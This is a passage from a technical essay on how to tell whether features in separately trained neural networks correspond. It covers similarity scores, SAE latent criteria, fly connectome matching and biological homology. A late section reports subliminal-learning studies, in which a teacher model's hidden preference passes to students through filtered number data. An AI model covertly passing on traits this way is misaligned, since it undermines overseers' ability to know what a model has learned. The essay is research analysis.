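At $\varphi=0$, each of these inputs activates a different unit, so the inner product is 0. At $\varphi=45°$, each input activates two units at 0.71 and the inputs share one of those units, so the inner product is 0.5. The task favours neither arrangement.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct rotated copies of one handwritten Japanese character. Different units again responded to different parts of the circle, with an offset that varied from run to run. The more two networks' offsets differed, the lower their CKA was, with a correlation of −0.91. The offset had no clear relation to how well a network reconstructed the images.

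The effect shrinks as more units cover the circle, if each unit still responds to the same range of angles. But training sometimes made many units respond identically, so that a network with 15 units behaved like one with four. The researchers also found varying offsets in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Robustness to weight noise similarly favours small weights, so the condition that fixes the geometry of linear networks may not be enough for nonlinear ones.

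This applies only if the task treats every angle alike. A network must use the image's orientation to tell a 6 from a 9, so a difference in offset could affect its function. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that the CKA of standard vision models changed with the angle of the images, but they didn't test whether this affected what the models could do.

### Simple features dominate the score

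Symmetries can hide the fact that two networks are equivalent. For anyone who treats a high similarity score as proof of a shared mechanism, the bias toward simple features is a more serious problem, because it can make different networks look alike.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for much more of the variation in the last hidden layer. When the researchers plotted the activations along the two directions of greatest variation, they saw two clusters that depended only on the easy feature.

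CKA and RSA give more weight to whatever varies most. Suppose that two networks share an easy feature that explains 80% of the variance in each, while the other 20% comes from a hard feature that is completely different in the two networks. If all the features are independent, CKA is

$$\frac{0.8^2}{0.8^2+0.2^2} = 0.94$$

Calibration would hardly change this, because the networks do share the easy feature. The score is misleading only if someone takes it to mean that they also share the hard feature.

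Lampinen and colleagues found a similar problem when they used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed hard, odd-or-even features could score as less similar to each other than either was to a network that computed only simple features. Some networks even scored as more similar to networks that computed entirely different features than to others that computed the same ones.

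The bias arises partly because networks learn easy features first and partly because there are more ways to compute a hard feature. Training a network on the hard feature first reduced the bias. The bias also doesn't always favour easy features. In one experiment, a type of vision network called a ResNet represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Some combinations of training methods also removed or reversed the bias in small networks.

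A feature that explains little variance can be as important to the output as one that explains more. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answers about the hard feature, without affecting its answers about the easy one, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy feature. A causal test can therefore detect a feature that hardly affects the similarity score.

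Matching individual latents by correlation avoids part of the problem, since correlation doesn't depend on how much each latent varies. But Lampinen and colleagues point out that SAEs may miss low-variance features altogether, because reconstructing high-variance features reduces the training loss more.

### Safe uses of a score

A calibrated score can narrow a huge number of possible matches to a shortlist for more demanding tests, and the permutation test limits how many unrelated pairs get through. At a 5% threshold, about 10 of 204 unrelated pairs would still pass by chance, so Gröger and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests. The number of inputs and neighbours matters too. Koepke and colleagues got very different results from the same models when they changed only the size of the collection.

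Rejecting a match because of a low score is riskier. Networks A and B had an RSA score of 0 even though they compute the same function, and the networks trained on rotated characters had lower CKA when their offsets differed. To miss as few counterparts as possible, a screen should therefore use a lenient cutoff or a second measure that allows for transformations such as $Q$.

A high similarity score doesn't by itself prove a shared mechanism. It can substitute for proof only if researchers have checked that kind of score against ablations or known algorithms in similar cases, as Li did with his cosine rule and Sun and Toneva did with congruity.

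Researchers can also make a high score more informative by preventing simple features from producing it. Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each category of photographs, so a shared ability to tell cats from cars couldn't raise the score. In the example with a CKA of 0.94, comparing the networks only on inputs with the same value of the easy feature would lower the score to about zero and show that their hard features are unrelated.

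## Do the criteria agree, and how should they be combined?

A high similarity score doesn't prove that two features share a mechanism, so the natural remedy is to ask for several kinds of evidence. But two criteria may agree only because they measure nearly the same thing, and then the second adds almost nothing. For SAE latents, some criteria are algebraically related.

### Direction, activation and effect

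*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* defines three similarities between latents from two SAEs on the same layer of one model. Two of them are the decoder cosine $c$, which compares directions, and the code cosine $\rho$, which compares activations. The third, *causal similarity*, compares what happens to the model's output after ablating each latent. If $F$ is the function that turns the layer's activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into an output, ablating latent $i$ changes the output by

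$$\mathbf{e}_i = F(\mathbf{x} - f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i) - F(\mathbf{x})$$

and the causal similarity of latents $i$ and $j$ is the cosine between their changes over all inputs:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb{E}\lVert\mathbf{e}_j\rVert^2}}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over inputs. Unlike Li's output error, this measure ignores the size of the changes. If ablating the second latent always moves the output in the same direction as ablating the first, but only half as far, the causal similarity is still 1.

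The first two similarities can disagree completely. Suppose a layer's activation vectors all point in the same direction and differ only in length. Two latents share that direction, but one is active when the length is at most 2 and the other when it is greater than 2. Then $c$ is 1, but $\rho$ is 0 because the two are never active together. Conversely, if two latents have perpendicular directions but always have the same activation, $c$ is 0 and $\rho$ is 1. The latents reconstruct the activation vectors perfectly in both cases, so even perfect reconstruction doesn't prevent the disagreement.

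Causal similarity is more closely tied to the other two. If $F$ is linear and multiplies the activation vector by a matrix $J$, then

$$s_{ij} = \rho\,\cos(J\mathbf{d}_i,\,J\mathbf{d}_j)$$

The second factor is the cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them. If $J$ only rotates and rescales the space, this cosine equals $c$, and causal similarity is the product $c\rho$ that also appears in Li's layer test. But $J$ usually stretches some directions and flattens others. For example, two latents with directions proportional to $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ have a $c$ of 0.98. If the output depends only on the second coordinate, ablating the two latents pushes the output in opposite directions, and their causal similarity is $-\rho$. Conversely, perpendicular directions can have identical effects.

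Real networks aren't linear, but the formula is a fair approximation if the ablation is small and $J$ hardly changes from one input to the next. It can be inaccurate when the ablation is large. For example, the function $z + 10z^3$ has a slope of 1 at $z=0$, so the formula predicts that lowering $z$ from 0 to $-1$ will lower the output by 1, but the output falls by 11.

In the linear case, causal similarity can't exceed $\rho$, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Two latents that are rarely active together therefore can't have similar effects on the output, whatever their directions. A researcher who has already found high causal similarity learns little from checking the activations. Checking causal similarity after the activations is more useful, because two latents can be active together and still have different effects.

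### Agreement without resemblance

Two criteria that can disagree in principle may not do so often. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* reports figures for two of the closest criteria, a latent's encoder weights and its decoder direction. It matches the latents of SAEs trained for Gemma-2-2B on 5 to 50 million tokens one-to-one to those of an SAE trained on 500 million, once by encoder and once by decoder. BatchTopK in the table is a variant of the TopK SAE.

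| SAE type and training tokens | Both matchings choose the same partner | Same partner, and both cosines at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| **ReLU, 5 million** | 76% | 28% |
| **ReLU, 50 million** | 85% | 47% |
| **BatchTopK, 5 million** | 67% | 2% |
| **BatchTopK, 50 million** | 83% | 29% |

The dictionaries had at least 16,384 latents, so two unrelated matchings would almost never give a latent the same partner by chance. But many of the partners they agree on are poor matches. For example, both matchings paired a latent for medical words, especially about cancer, with a latent for mathematical expressions and code. Another pair, for comparatives such as those followed by "than", had cosines averaging above 0.8 and the same meaning in both SAEs.

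The two matchings probably agree so often because training adjusts a latent's encoder and decoder together. The study proves that they will agree given enough data, if the training objective has essentially one best solution and training finds it. Shared starting weights may also contribute. In two of the three published examples, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs, which would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, both matchings could be pairing latents that still carry traces of those weights but have since learned different things. The SAEs differed only in how much data they were trained on, so the figures could well be lower for SAEs trained from different seeds.

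*A Joint Graph Inference Case Study* (2015) tested the overlap between two criteria in the worm *C. elegans*. The worm's neurons have chemical and electrical connections, which give two wiring diagrams of the same cells. An algorithm tried to match the neurons in one diagram to those in the other by their connection patterns, with up to 180 correct pairs supplied in advance. It did much better than chance but not perfectly. According to the study, a perfect result would have meant that researchers could drop either diagram and lose little. The imperfect result is a reason to use both.

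### What a second criterion is worth

Suppose that a latent has 1,000 candidate partners in another network and exactly one is its counterpart. Before any evidence, the odds that a given candidate is the right one are 1 to 999. The counterpart passes a first test, and so do 2% of the others. Passing is then 50 times as likely for the counterpart as for a wrong candidate, and this number is the test's *likelihood ratio*. On a second test, which 2.5% of wrong candidates pass, the ratio is 40. If the tests are independent, the odds for a candidate that passes both are

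$$\frac{1}{999}\times 50\times 40 \approx 2$$

or 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The first test leaves the counterpart and about 20 wrong candidates, and the second leaves the counterpart and, on average, half a wrong one.

If the second test only repeats the first, the same 20 wrong candidates pass again. The probability that a passing candidate is the correct match stays at 1 in 21, or about 5%, even though it has passed two tests that each look strict. If only five of the 20 pass the second test, the probability rises to about 17%.

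The important figure is how often wrong candidates that pass the first test also pass the second. Randomly shuffled pairs, the usual baseline, can't be used to estimate this rate because so few of them pass the first test. Researchers need near misses, such as a fur detector paired with a detector for dogs' bodies. To get them, they can run the second test on each latent's second- and third-best candidates from the first, most of which must be wrong if a latent has only one counterpart.

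The calculation also assumes that a counterpart exists. Paulo and Belrose matched 42% of latents between two seeds. If only that share of latents have a counterpart, the 67% drops to about 46%.

### Sums, averages and vetoes

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication above into addition. In base 10, the starting odds contribute −3.0 and the two tests contribute 1.7 and 1.6, for a total of 0.3, which is the logarithm of 2. Adding scores is therefore a sound way to combine criteria if each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the criteria are independent.

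Kist (2026), in *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, proposes a weighted sum for comparing whole architectures:

$$S_{\text{total}} = \alpha S_{\text{structural}} + \beta S_{\text{functional}} + \gamma S_{\text{interaction}}$$

Measures of structural similarity compare the networks' layers and connections, while measures of functional similarity compare their outputs or internal representations. Kist argues that neither kind is enough alone. The same small architecture can compute AND, OR or XOR depending on its weights, and convolutional networks and transformers can both classify images despite their different structures.

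This opinion article gives neither values for the weights nor a way to compute the interaction term. The likelihood calculation suggests that the term could correct for overlap between criteria. If the second test only repeats the first, the interaction has to contribute −1.6 to cancel the double counting. Without an interaction term, a high score on one criterion can also make up for a low score on another. With equal weights, scores of 1.0 and 0.2 give the same total as 0.6 and 0.6, although the 0.2 might be a good reason to reject the match.

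Averaging scores has the same weakness, which missing evidence can make worse. In *A hierarchical framework for cortical and subcortical gray-matter parcellation*, Venkadesh, Tian and colleagues (2026) matched brain regions across mice, rats, marmosets, macaques and humans. They gave each match a "homology confidence index", the average of up to three scores between 0 and 1. The first score reflects how directly the region's names in existing atlases correspond, the second whether the region lies in the same direction from other regions in each species, and the third whether its connections have similar relative strengths in mice and marmosets. The index ranges from 0.818 for the inferior temporal cortex to 0.985 for the amygdala.

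The index averages whatever scores are available, so a region can look more secure because nobody has tested its connections. Only 11 regions had a connection score, and all eight regions with an index above 0.95 lacked one. For example, the amygdala's index is the average of 1.00 for names and 0.97 for position, and a connection score of 0.80 would have lowered it to 0.92.

Averaging can also hide a weak result. The connection score is 1 minus the average difference between a connection's rank in the two species, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. Two random rankings would score about 0.67. The medial temporal cortex scored only slightly better, at 0.73, but its index is still at least 0.87 because its names match perfectly and its position is similar across species. The names aren't fully independent evidence, since anatomists presumably chose many of them after comparing positions and connections.

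The third option is to reject a match that fails any one criterion, as Patterson's conjunction test does when one animal has both structures. *Connectivity reveals homology between the visual systems of the human and macaque* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied a rule like this to 20 human and 10 macaque brain regions. It described each region by its connections to 18 other regions that earlier work had matched between the species, once using the nerve fibres visible in brain scans and once using correlated activity at rest. A pair counted as homologous only if the two regions had a cosine similarity above 0.6 on both descriptions.

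Of the 200 possible pairs, 25 passed on fibres and 153 passed on activity. 24 pairs passed on both, so the activity test ruled out only one of the pairs that had passed on fibres. Because more than three quarters of all pairs pass the activity test, passing it raises the odds of a match by a factor of about 1.3 at most. The two tests also rely on the same 18 reference regions, so an error there would affect both. The surviving pairs don't give a clear correspondence either. Macaque V1, the first visual area of the cortex, passes both tests with five human regions, including the motion area V5/MT+, which anatomists usually match to a different macaque area.

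A stricter veto also rejects more true counterparts. If each of five tests wrongly rejects 10% of true counterparts, and these errors are independent, only 59% of true counterparts pass all five. Trott found that previous-token heads formed at a consistent time but in varying layers, so a rule requiring the same layer would reject many good matches between those heads.

A criterion is safest to use as a veto when true counterparts almost never fail it, even if many wrong candidates also pass. Suppose 99% of counterparts and 50% of wrong candidates pass a test. Passing only about doubles the odds of a match, but failing divides them by 50. Position can work like this for induction heads, because an ordinary transformer can't form one in its first layer. A candidate there can be rejected, whereas being in a later layer is hardly evidence of a match. This difference between passing and failing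 is hard to represent with a single weight in a sum of scores.

### Matching neurons across flies

Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they match neurons across wiring diagrams, or *connectomes*, from different fruit flies. A fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons, and their shapes and connections vary a little from fly to fly. Researchers can match neurons by shape and position, usually with a program called NBLAST, or by their connections. *Connectivity Is All You Need* notes that matching a new connectome to an existing one usually still requires experts to check and correct the results.

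*Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* describes how researchers matched neurons between two female flies, starting with shape. They aligned the two brains in space, calculated NBLAST scores and inspected the best candidates by eye. The clear matches received shared labels, so the researchers could then compare the difficult neurons by their connections to the labelled ones. This partly answers Lauder's objection that a match based on connections takes the identity of the neighbours for granted.

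Earlier researchers had proposed 5,235 cell types based mainly on the shapes of neurons in the first brain. The new study treated each type as a prediction about the second brain. Although it estimated that 99% of the first brain's neurons had a very similar-looking neuron in the second, it couldn't find 32% of the cell types again.

The earlier researchers had also split some types further by repeatedly clustering neurons according to their connections. Only 14% of the resulting 640 types reappeared. According to the study, repeated clustering within one dataset can select features peculiar to that animal. The study also assigns neurons with similar wiring to different types if they come from different developmental lineages or use different neurotransmitters.

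Matsliah, Salmon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Sex Differences in the Drosophila Ventral Nerve Cord Through Connectome Alignment*, took nearly the opposite approach. They matched neurons in the nerve cords of a male and a female fly (roughly the equivalent of a spinal cord) using connections alone. If $A_{ij}$ is the number of synapses from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in one fly, and $B$ is the same table for the other, the algorithm looks for the one-to-one pairing $\pi$ that maximises the overlap

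$$\sum_{i,j}\min\left(A_{ij},\,B_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\right)$$

Because it pairs all the neurons at once, the method doesn't need to know any neighbours in advance.

Matsliah and colleagues then checked the wiring matches against shape. An expert reviewed 300 neurons whose wiring match differed from their best shape match, as scored by NBLAST, and preferred the wiring match in 62% of cases and the shape match in 7%. The expert looked at connections as well as shapes, so this wasn't a fully independent test. A larger review of 2,899 neurons gave shape a better chance by considering the top five NBLAST candidates. Another expert preferred the wiring match about 75% of the time and the shape match about 22%.

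This is good evidence for the similarity-score view. A single score did better than a rival criterion, probably because a table of all the connections among thousands of neurons contains a lot of information. But the score wasn't enough by itself, because the left and right sides of a nerve cord have nearly the same wiring and the algorithm could swap them until the researchers marked the sides. Strict one-to-one matching was also wrong for many neurons. Even between two males, 34% of shared cell types had different numbers of neurons, so Matsliah and colleagues allowed neurons to move to a better match afterwards.

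### Is a combination just a richer score?

A defender of similarity scores can accept the case for several criteria and still object that combining them is only another way of maximising a score. This is formally correct, because any consistent ranking of candidates is equivalent to some score. The likelihood calculation gives each candidate a probability, and the best match is the candidate with the highest one. Vetoes fit in as well, because any pair that fails a test can be given a score of minus infinity.

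The remaining difference is whether researchers keep some evidence out of the score. Suppose that a latent has 1,000 candidates, none of which is its counterpart, and that two independent criteria both follow a bell curve. If researchers choose the candidate that scores highest on the first criterion, it will be about 3.2 standard deviations above average on that criterion by luck alone. It will typically be average on the second, which exposes the mistake. If they instead choose the candidate with the highest sum, it will be about 2.3 standard deviations above average on both, so the criteria will seem to agree only because of how the candidate was selected.

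Some partial remedies use only the score. Researchers can compare the winner with the best of many random candidates, as Gröger and colleagues' permutation test does, and reject it if it is no better. They can also recompute the score on new inputs, which removes the part of the score due to luck. But a fur detector and a dog-body detector will correlate on new photographs too. To refute that match, researchers need evidence the score didn't include, such as the detectors' effects on their networks' outputs. If those effects had been one term in the score, a high enough correlation could have outweighed them.

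Researchers may also leave a criterion out because they want to study it in the matched pairs. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* paired certain visual neurons across two fly brains by NBLAST score alone, then examined how those neurons connect to a group of cells involved in memory. Had connections been used to choose the pairs, any similarity in the connections would have been partly a result of that choice. Likewise, Wang and colleagues could treat similar layer depths as a finding only because their score left depth out.

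Holding back evidence for testing makes the matching less accurate. A reasonable compromise is to match on all the criteria but one, test the pairs on the one left out, repeat this for each criterion, and use all of them for the final pairing. The test is still useful only if matches can fail it. The results of Li's cosine rule and the output test rarely differed, so the output test could rule out few of the rule's matches. Ablation is a more demanding test for two separately trained networks matched by activations alone, because two latents can be active on the same inputs but affect different outputs.

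## Where the comparison with biology fails

A biologist who matches a bat's wing to a human arm infers that both limbs derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Two separately trained networks have no such ancestor. Each starts from its own random weights, which contain no curve detector or induction head, and develops these parts during training. In biological terms, the likeness between the parts is at most homoplasy, a similarity not inherited from a common ancestor.

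In *Measuring Neural Network Similarity*, Kist borrows vocabulary from biology but concedes that networks have no phylogenetic inheritance, and treats architectures as the lineages instead. In Kist's usage, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image classifiers with a common design, are homologous. But a design specifies layers and connections, and training then determines which unit, if any, will detect wheels.

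*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* compares recurring features to convergent evolution, and suggests that a whole circuit recurring is most like the same mutation arising several times. If the networks share an architecture and training data, parallelism may be a better term than convergence, because their starting points are similar.

Anatomists found homologies long before anyone explained them by descent. *On the Independence of Systematics* points out that Darwin treated the hierarchy of species and larger groups as an established fact that his theory had to explain. Interpretability researchers may likewise be collecting correspondences that a later theory will explain. But unlike early anatomists, who didn't know how species had originated, these researchers know how each network was made and that it didn't inherit its features.

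### What would make a match correct

Shared data, a shared training objective and a shared architecture can explain why two networks both have a wheel detector, but these common causes don't make one particular pairing correct. Suppose network A has one wheel detector and network B has two equally good ones. If these were bones, there would be a fact about which of B's two derived from the same ancestral bone as A's, or whether both did, even if nobody could discover it. Independently trained networks have no common ancestor, so there is no such fact about their detectors.

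*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why unit numbers don't help match features across networks. In an ordinary layer, every unit can learn every feature equally easily, so the random starting weights decide which unit learns which feature. Suppose a layer with two inputs needs one unit with incoming weights (2, 0) and another with (0, 2). The squared weights add up to 8 whichever unit has which weights.

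Researchers can break this tie by building fixed weights into the architecture and training adjustable weights that are added to them. If unit 1 has the fixed weights (1, 0) and unit 2 has (0, 1), unit 1 can reach (2, 0) by adding (1, 0), and unit 2 can reach (0, 2) by adding (0, 1). The squares of the adjustable weights then add up to 2. If the units swapped roles, they would have to add (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and the squares would add up to 10. Training tends to favour small adjustable weights, so the same unit should get the same role in every run.

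The trick fails if the units don't differ on the inputs the network actually receives. For example, if the two inputs are always equal, the fixed weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same effect, and the units are interchangeable again. When the trick works, units with the same number correspond across runs, and researchers know the correct match because they built it in, whereas ordinary networks have no built-in match.

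The best replacement for descent is probably a common source in the data, so that two parts correspond if they represent the same property of the input. Researchers can check this on artificial data, where they put in the features themselves. Nobody has a list of the features in real data, and even a complete list would not determine which of B's two wheel detectors matches A's, because all three represent the same property. Another option is to say that two parts correspond if one can perform the other's function. Grant's transfers of activity between networks test something close to this.

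The two definitions can give different answers. Two networks might both represent whether a word is plural, but only one might use this to choose the next verb. Anyone who claims a match therefore has to specify which definition they mean, whereas biologists can agree on what would make two traits homologous even when they disagree about the evidence.

### A congruence test without a family tree

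Patterson's congruence test needs a family tree, and separate training runs don't have one. A tree-building program will still produce a tree from any table of distances between models, but the tree's branches would reflect similar data or design.

One possible substitute is *cycle consistency*, which researchers in computer vision use to match points across many images. If a latent in network A matches one in B, and that one matches one in C, then the latent in C should match the original latent in A. If it matches a different one, at least one of the three matches is wrong. *Multi-Image Semantic Matching by Mining Consistent Features* (2017) gives the general condition. If $P_{ij}$ is the table of matches between images $i$ and $j$, with a 1 for each matched pair and 0 elsewhere, then every loop closes exactly when

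$$P_{ij} = X_i X_j^{\top}$$

where $X_i$ matches the points in image $i$ to a single shared list. All the matches must therefore be consistent with one common list of features, which is what the data would provide if they were the common source.

Like congruence, this test can reject a match that looked good by itself. With 1,000 latents per network, a loop of random matches would close about once in 1,000 tries. But wrong matches aren't always random. If a fur detector in A matches a dog-body detector in B, and both match a fur detector in C, the loop closes even though two of the matches are wrong.

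*Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) applied the idea to models that represent images and text in one space. It fitted rotations between the models' spaces, and going from one model to another through a third worked almost as well as going directly. This is good evidence that whole representations share a common geometry, but it doesn't identify single features. Round trips between two models are weaker evidence. If both rotations are fitted to the same data, the best rotation from B to A is the reverse of the best one from A to B, so the trip will end where it began even if the models have little in common.

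Connections allow a more demanding test. If two latents in A are strongly connected, their partners in B should be too. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, tested this with SAEs trained from different seeds on two neighbouring layers of Pythia-70M. For each pair of latents, one in each layer, an *attribution graph* records how much a small change in the earlier latent would affect the later one. Li used matches between the latents to translate one seed's graph into another's, and scored the result by

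$$1 - \frac{\lVert W - \widehat{W}\rVert^2}{\lVert W\rVert^2}$$

where $W$ is the true graph and $\widehat{W}$ the translated one. A perfect translation scores 1, and a graph with no connections at all scores 0.

One-to-one matching scored only 0.22. When Li instead described each latent as a combination of a few latents from the other seed, the score rose to 0.57, higher than random combinations scored in any pair of runs. The underlying network was the same throughout, and so were its real connections. Many matches would therefore fail a strict test of connections between single latents even within one network, and at least as many would probably fail between two separately trained networks.

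Researchers can also test all the matches at once by averaging two networks' weights. If we average the earlier two-unit network, $y = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, with a copy whose units have swapped places, each unit's incoming weights become (0, 0), the average of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the output is always 0. Matching the units correctly before averaging gives us the original network back.

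Git Re-Basin finds such matches from the weights. According to *DeepWeightFlow* (2026), it reorders one network's hidden units so that its weights match the other's as closely as possible. It solves a one-to-one matching problem for each layer in turn and repeats until the matches stop changing. Reordering one layer changes the weights of the next, so the matches must be consistent across layers. Researchers then move in a straight line from one set of weights to the other and check whether the loss (the error that training minimises) rises on the way.

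According to *BUMP* (2026), this at first worked only for networks with a particular kind of normalisation and 16 to 32 times the usual width. Later work extended it to other networks. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) found paths with little or no rise in loss between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between vision transformers, but had to allow for more than reordering.

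This test is probably the closest substitute for congruence, because each match has to work together with all the others. It can't establish a common origin, since independently trained networks pass it. Passing also doesn't confirm every pair. A very wide network may have many near-duplicate units, so several different pairings could work equally well, and a more general alignment doesn't pair individual units at all.

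### Function, position and the choice of parts

Interpretability researchers rely most on function, the criterion that the classical anatomists set aside. Anatomists had to avoid mistaking a shared function for common descent, but that risk doesn't arise with separately trained networks. Researchers mostly want to know whether an explanation of one network also applies to another, so what a part does matters more to them than where it came from. Researchers who adopt the anatomists' criteria should therefore not adopt their ranking of those criteria.

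The same goes for position and connections. Geoffroy's criterion works because descendants tend to keep their ancestors' arrangement of parts even when the parts take on new uses. A separately trained network inherits no arrangement. The position of an induction head, for example, largely follows from its function.

Position is also only partly meaningful in a network, because layers have an order but the heads within a layer usually don't. A bone, in contrast, has neighbours on every side. The conjunction test is less useful as well, because networks often have several parts that do the same job, such as previous-token heads. In a body, two candidates can't both be the counterpart of a single ancestral part unless that part was duplicated.

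SAE latents, unlike bones, also depend on the tool used to find them. Two anatomists who dissect the same arm will find the same long bones, but two SAEs trained on the same layer often learn different latents. In Li's experiment, only 20% of latent directions could be reproduced adequately by a single direction from another seed.

Li's SAEs also keep only the 32 most active latents on each input. When Li compared the connections of one seed's active latents with those of all the latents in another seed, the score was 0.85. It fell to 0.47 when the comparison included only the second seed's active latents. Restoring the 10% of that seed's inactive latents closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the drop. Much of the apparent difference in connections therefore came from latents that fell just below the cutoff.

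This is partly a difference of degree. Biologists also have to decide what counts as a part, especially in the brain, where regions have less obvious boundaries than bones. Units and attention heads are more like bones, because the architecture fixes their boundaries.

### What researchers can do with networks

In other ways, networks are much easier to study than animals. Researchers can read every weight, save copies throughout training and change a single part exactly. They can also train 50 networks from scratch and count how many develop an induction head, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of vertebrates to see whether a wishbone would appear again.

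Independently trained networks have no common ancestor, but this matters less for interpretability than it would for biology. Biologists reconstructing a family tree have to filter out homoplasy, which is similarity that evolved independently. In interpretability, independent recurrence is the main result of interest, because a feature that arises in nearly every run will probably arise in the next one too. Common ancestry would weaken that inference, because the networks could have inherited the feature from the same source.

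Repeated training also lets researchers vary one cause at a time. They can keep the starting weights and shuffle the order of the training data, or keep the order and change the starting weights. This requires accurate records of how each model was trained. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) had to train their own models for *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* after finding that some published Pythia models had the same starting weights, although they were supposed to differ.

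### Models with real ancestry

Some networks do share an ancestor. If two developers fine-tune the same base model, units with the same number in the two versions derive from the same unit in the base. This shared origin makes them homologous, even if they have acquired different functions, like the jaw bones that became part of the mammalian ear.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, tested whether two models had a common ancestor. They matched the models' hidden units by their weights and checked whether units tended to match those with the same number in the other model. Among 21 models with the same architecture, the test identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as its ancestor had been trained on.

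A second test works even if someone has shuffled the units. In many current language models, a hidden unit computes two numbers from separate sets of incoming weights, applies a nonlinear function to one, and multiplies them. Zhu and colleagues matched units between two models once by the first number and once by the second, then checked whether the two matchings agreed. The matchings agreed strongly for related models but no more than chance would predict for the 141 unrelated pairs.

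The unrelated models differed in other ways too, so Zhu and colleagues trained two seven-billion-parameter models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. The *p*-value, the probability of at least as much agreement by chance, was 0.81 after 100 million tokens, 0.44 after 1 billion, 0.34 after 10 billion and 0.03 after 18 billion. One value that low in four isn't surprising, but it could also be an early sign of convergence, since full training runs are far longer.

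These results count against widespread one-to-one matches between units. In a layer of 10,000 units, two unrelated matchings would typically have a correlation within about 0.01 of zero. If the two matchings paired even 3% of the units the same way, the correlation would be about 0.03, which would be easy to distinguish from chance when combined over many layers. The models could still share many features, because features are usually directions rather than individual units.

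Repeated fine-tuning produces real family trees. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) found that models' weights tend to differ more the further apart the models are on the tree. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, reconstructed trees without access to the weights. Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probability to its training examples, and its descendants inherit this tendency. Given those examples and the identity of the root model, the method identified the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guesses in most of the trees. It doesn't cover merged models, which combine the weights of two or more parents and so don't fit a tree.

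Patterson's congruence test applies again when the models have a family tree. If two models fine-tuned from one base both have a latent for declining medical questions, but the base and their other relatives lack it, the latent probably arose twice. Researchers would first have to check that the SAE for the base model hadn't missed it.

Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's outputs, is less clear. A student with its own random starting weights inherits no parts from the teacher, and Zhu and colleagues count the two models as independent. But a student that starts from the same base model as its teacher shares ancestry with it.

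Cloud and colleagues, in work first released in 2025, suggested that this difference might have a visible effect. They gave a teacher model a preference for a particular animal, had it generate data such as number sequences, and removed any reference to the animal. Student models trained on these data acquired the preference, an effect called *subliminal learning*, but the preference didn't pass between models with independent starting weights. Their explanation was that if both models start from the same weights, learning to imitate the teacher on any data also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly argued that the student must share the teacher's internal links between preferences and numbers, which separate training wouldn't reproduce.

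Tang and colleagues have since found that shared starting weights aren't necessary. They trained students on a teacher's numbers and counted how many ended up with a stronger preference for the animal than any control student. The table gives the share of students that did, then the median percentage-point gain in those students' probability of naming the animal. "Same data" means the same order of training data for Pythia and the same collection of text for OLMo.

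| What teacher and student shared | Pythia | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| **Same model** | 97%, 35.3 points | 86%, 9.6 points |
| **Starting weights only** | 47%, 6.0 points | 37%, 2.1 points |
| **Same data only** | 16%, 1.9 points | 48%, 3.4 points |
| **Neither** | 19%, 0.8 points | 37%, 2.5 points |

In Pythia, shared starting weights clearly helped hidden preferences pass from teacher to student. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage. Preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo. When students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. The transfer of a hidden trait from one model to another therefore does not prove that they have a common ancestor.

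### Individuals of one species

Networks that differ only in their seed may be more like individuals of one species than like different species. Neuroscientists comparing individuals already know they are looking at the same brain area in each, and can ask what kind of mapping relates one animal's responses to another's. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) defines the *inter-animal transform class* as the strictest set of mappings that predicts one individual's responses from another's as accurately as possible. By this standard, a model resembles the brain if the same kinds of mapping work between the model and real animals, in both directions.

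They first treated vision networks trained from different seeds as the individuals. Linear maps between the activations of the same layer in two networks were only moderately accurate, but the layer's inputs to its activation function were almost linearly related. These networks used softplus, $\sigma(z)=\log(1+e^z)$, a smooth version of ReLU. Suppose a unit in one network receives −2, 0 and 2 on three images, and a unit in the other receives 2, 0 and −2. Their activations are 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13 in the first network and 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13 in the second. A straight line through the two outer points would predict 1.56 for the middle one, more than twice the correct value.

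Thobani and colleagues therefore undid the activation function, applied a linear map and then applied the function again:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \sigma\left(A\,\sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{x}) + \mathbf{b}\right)$$

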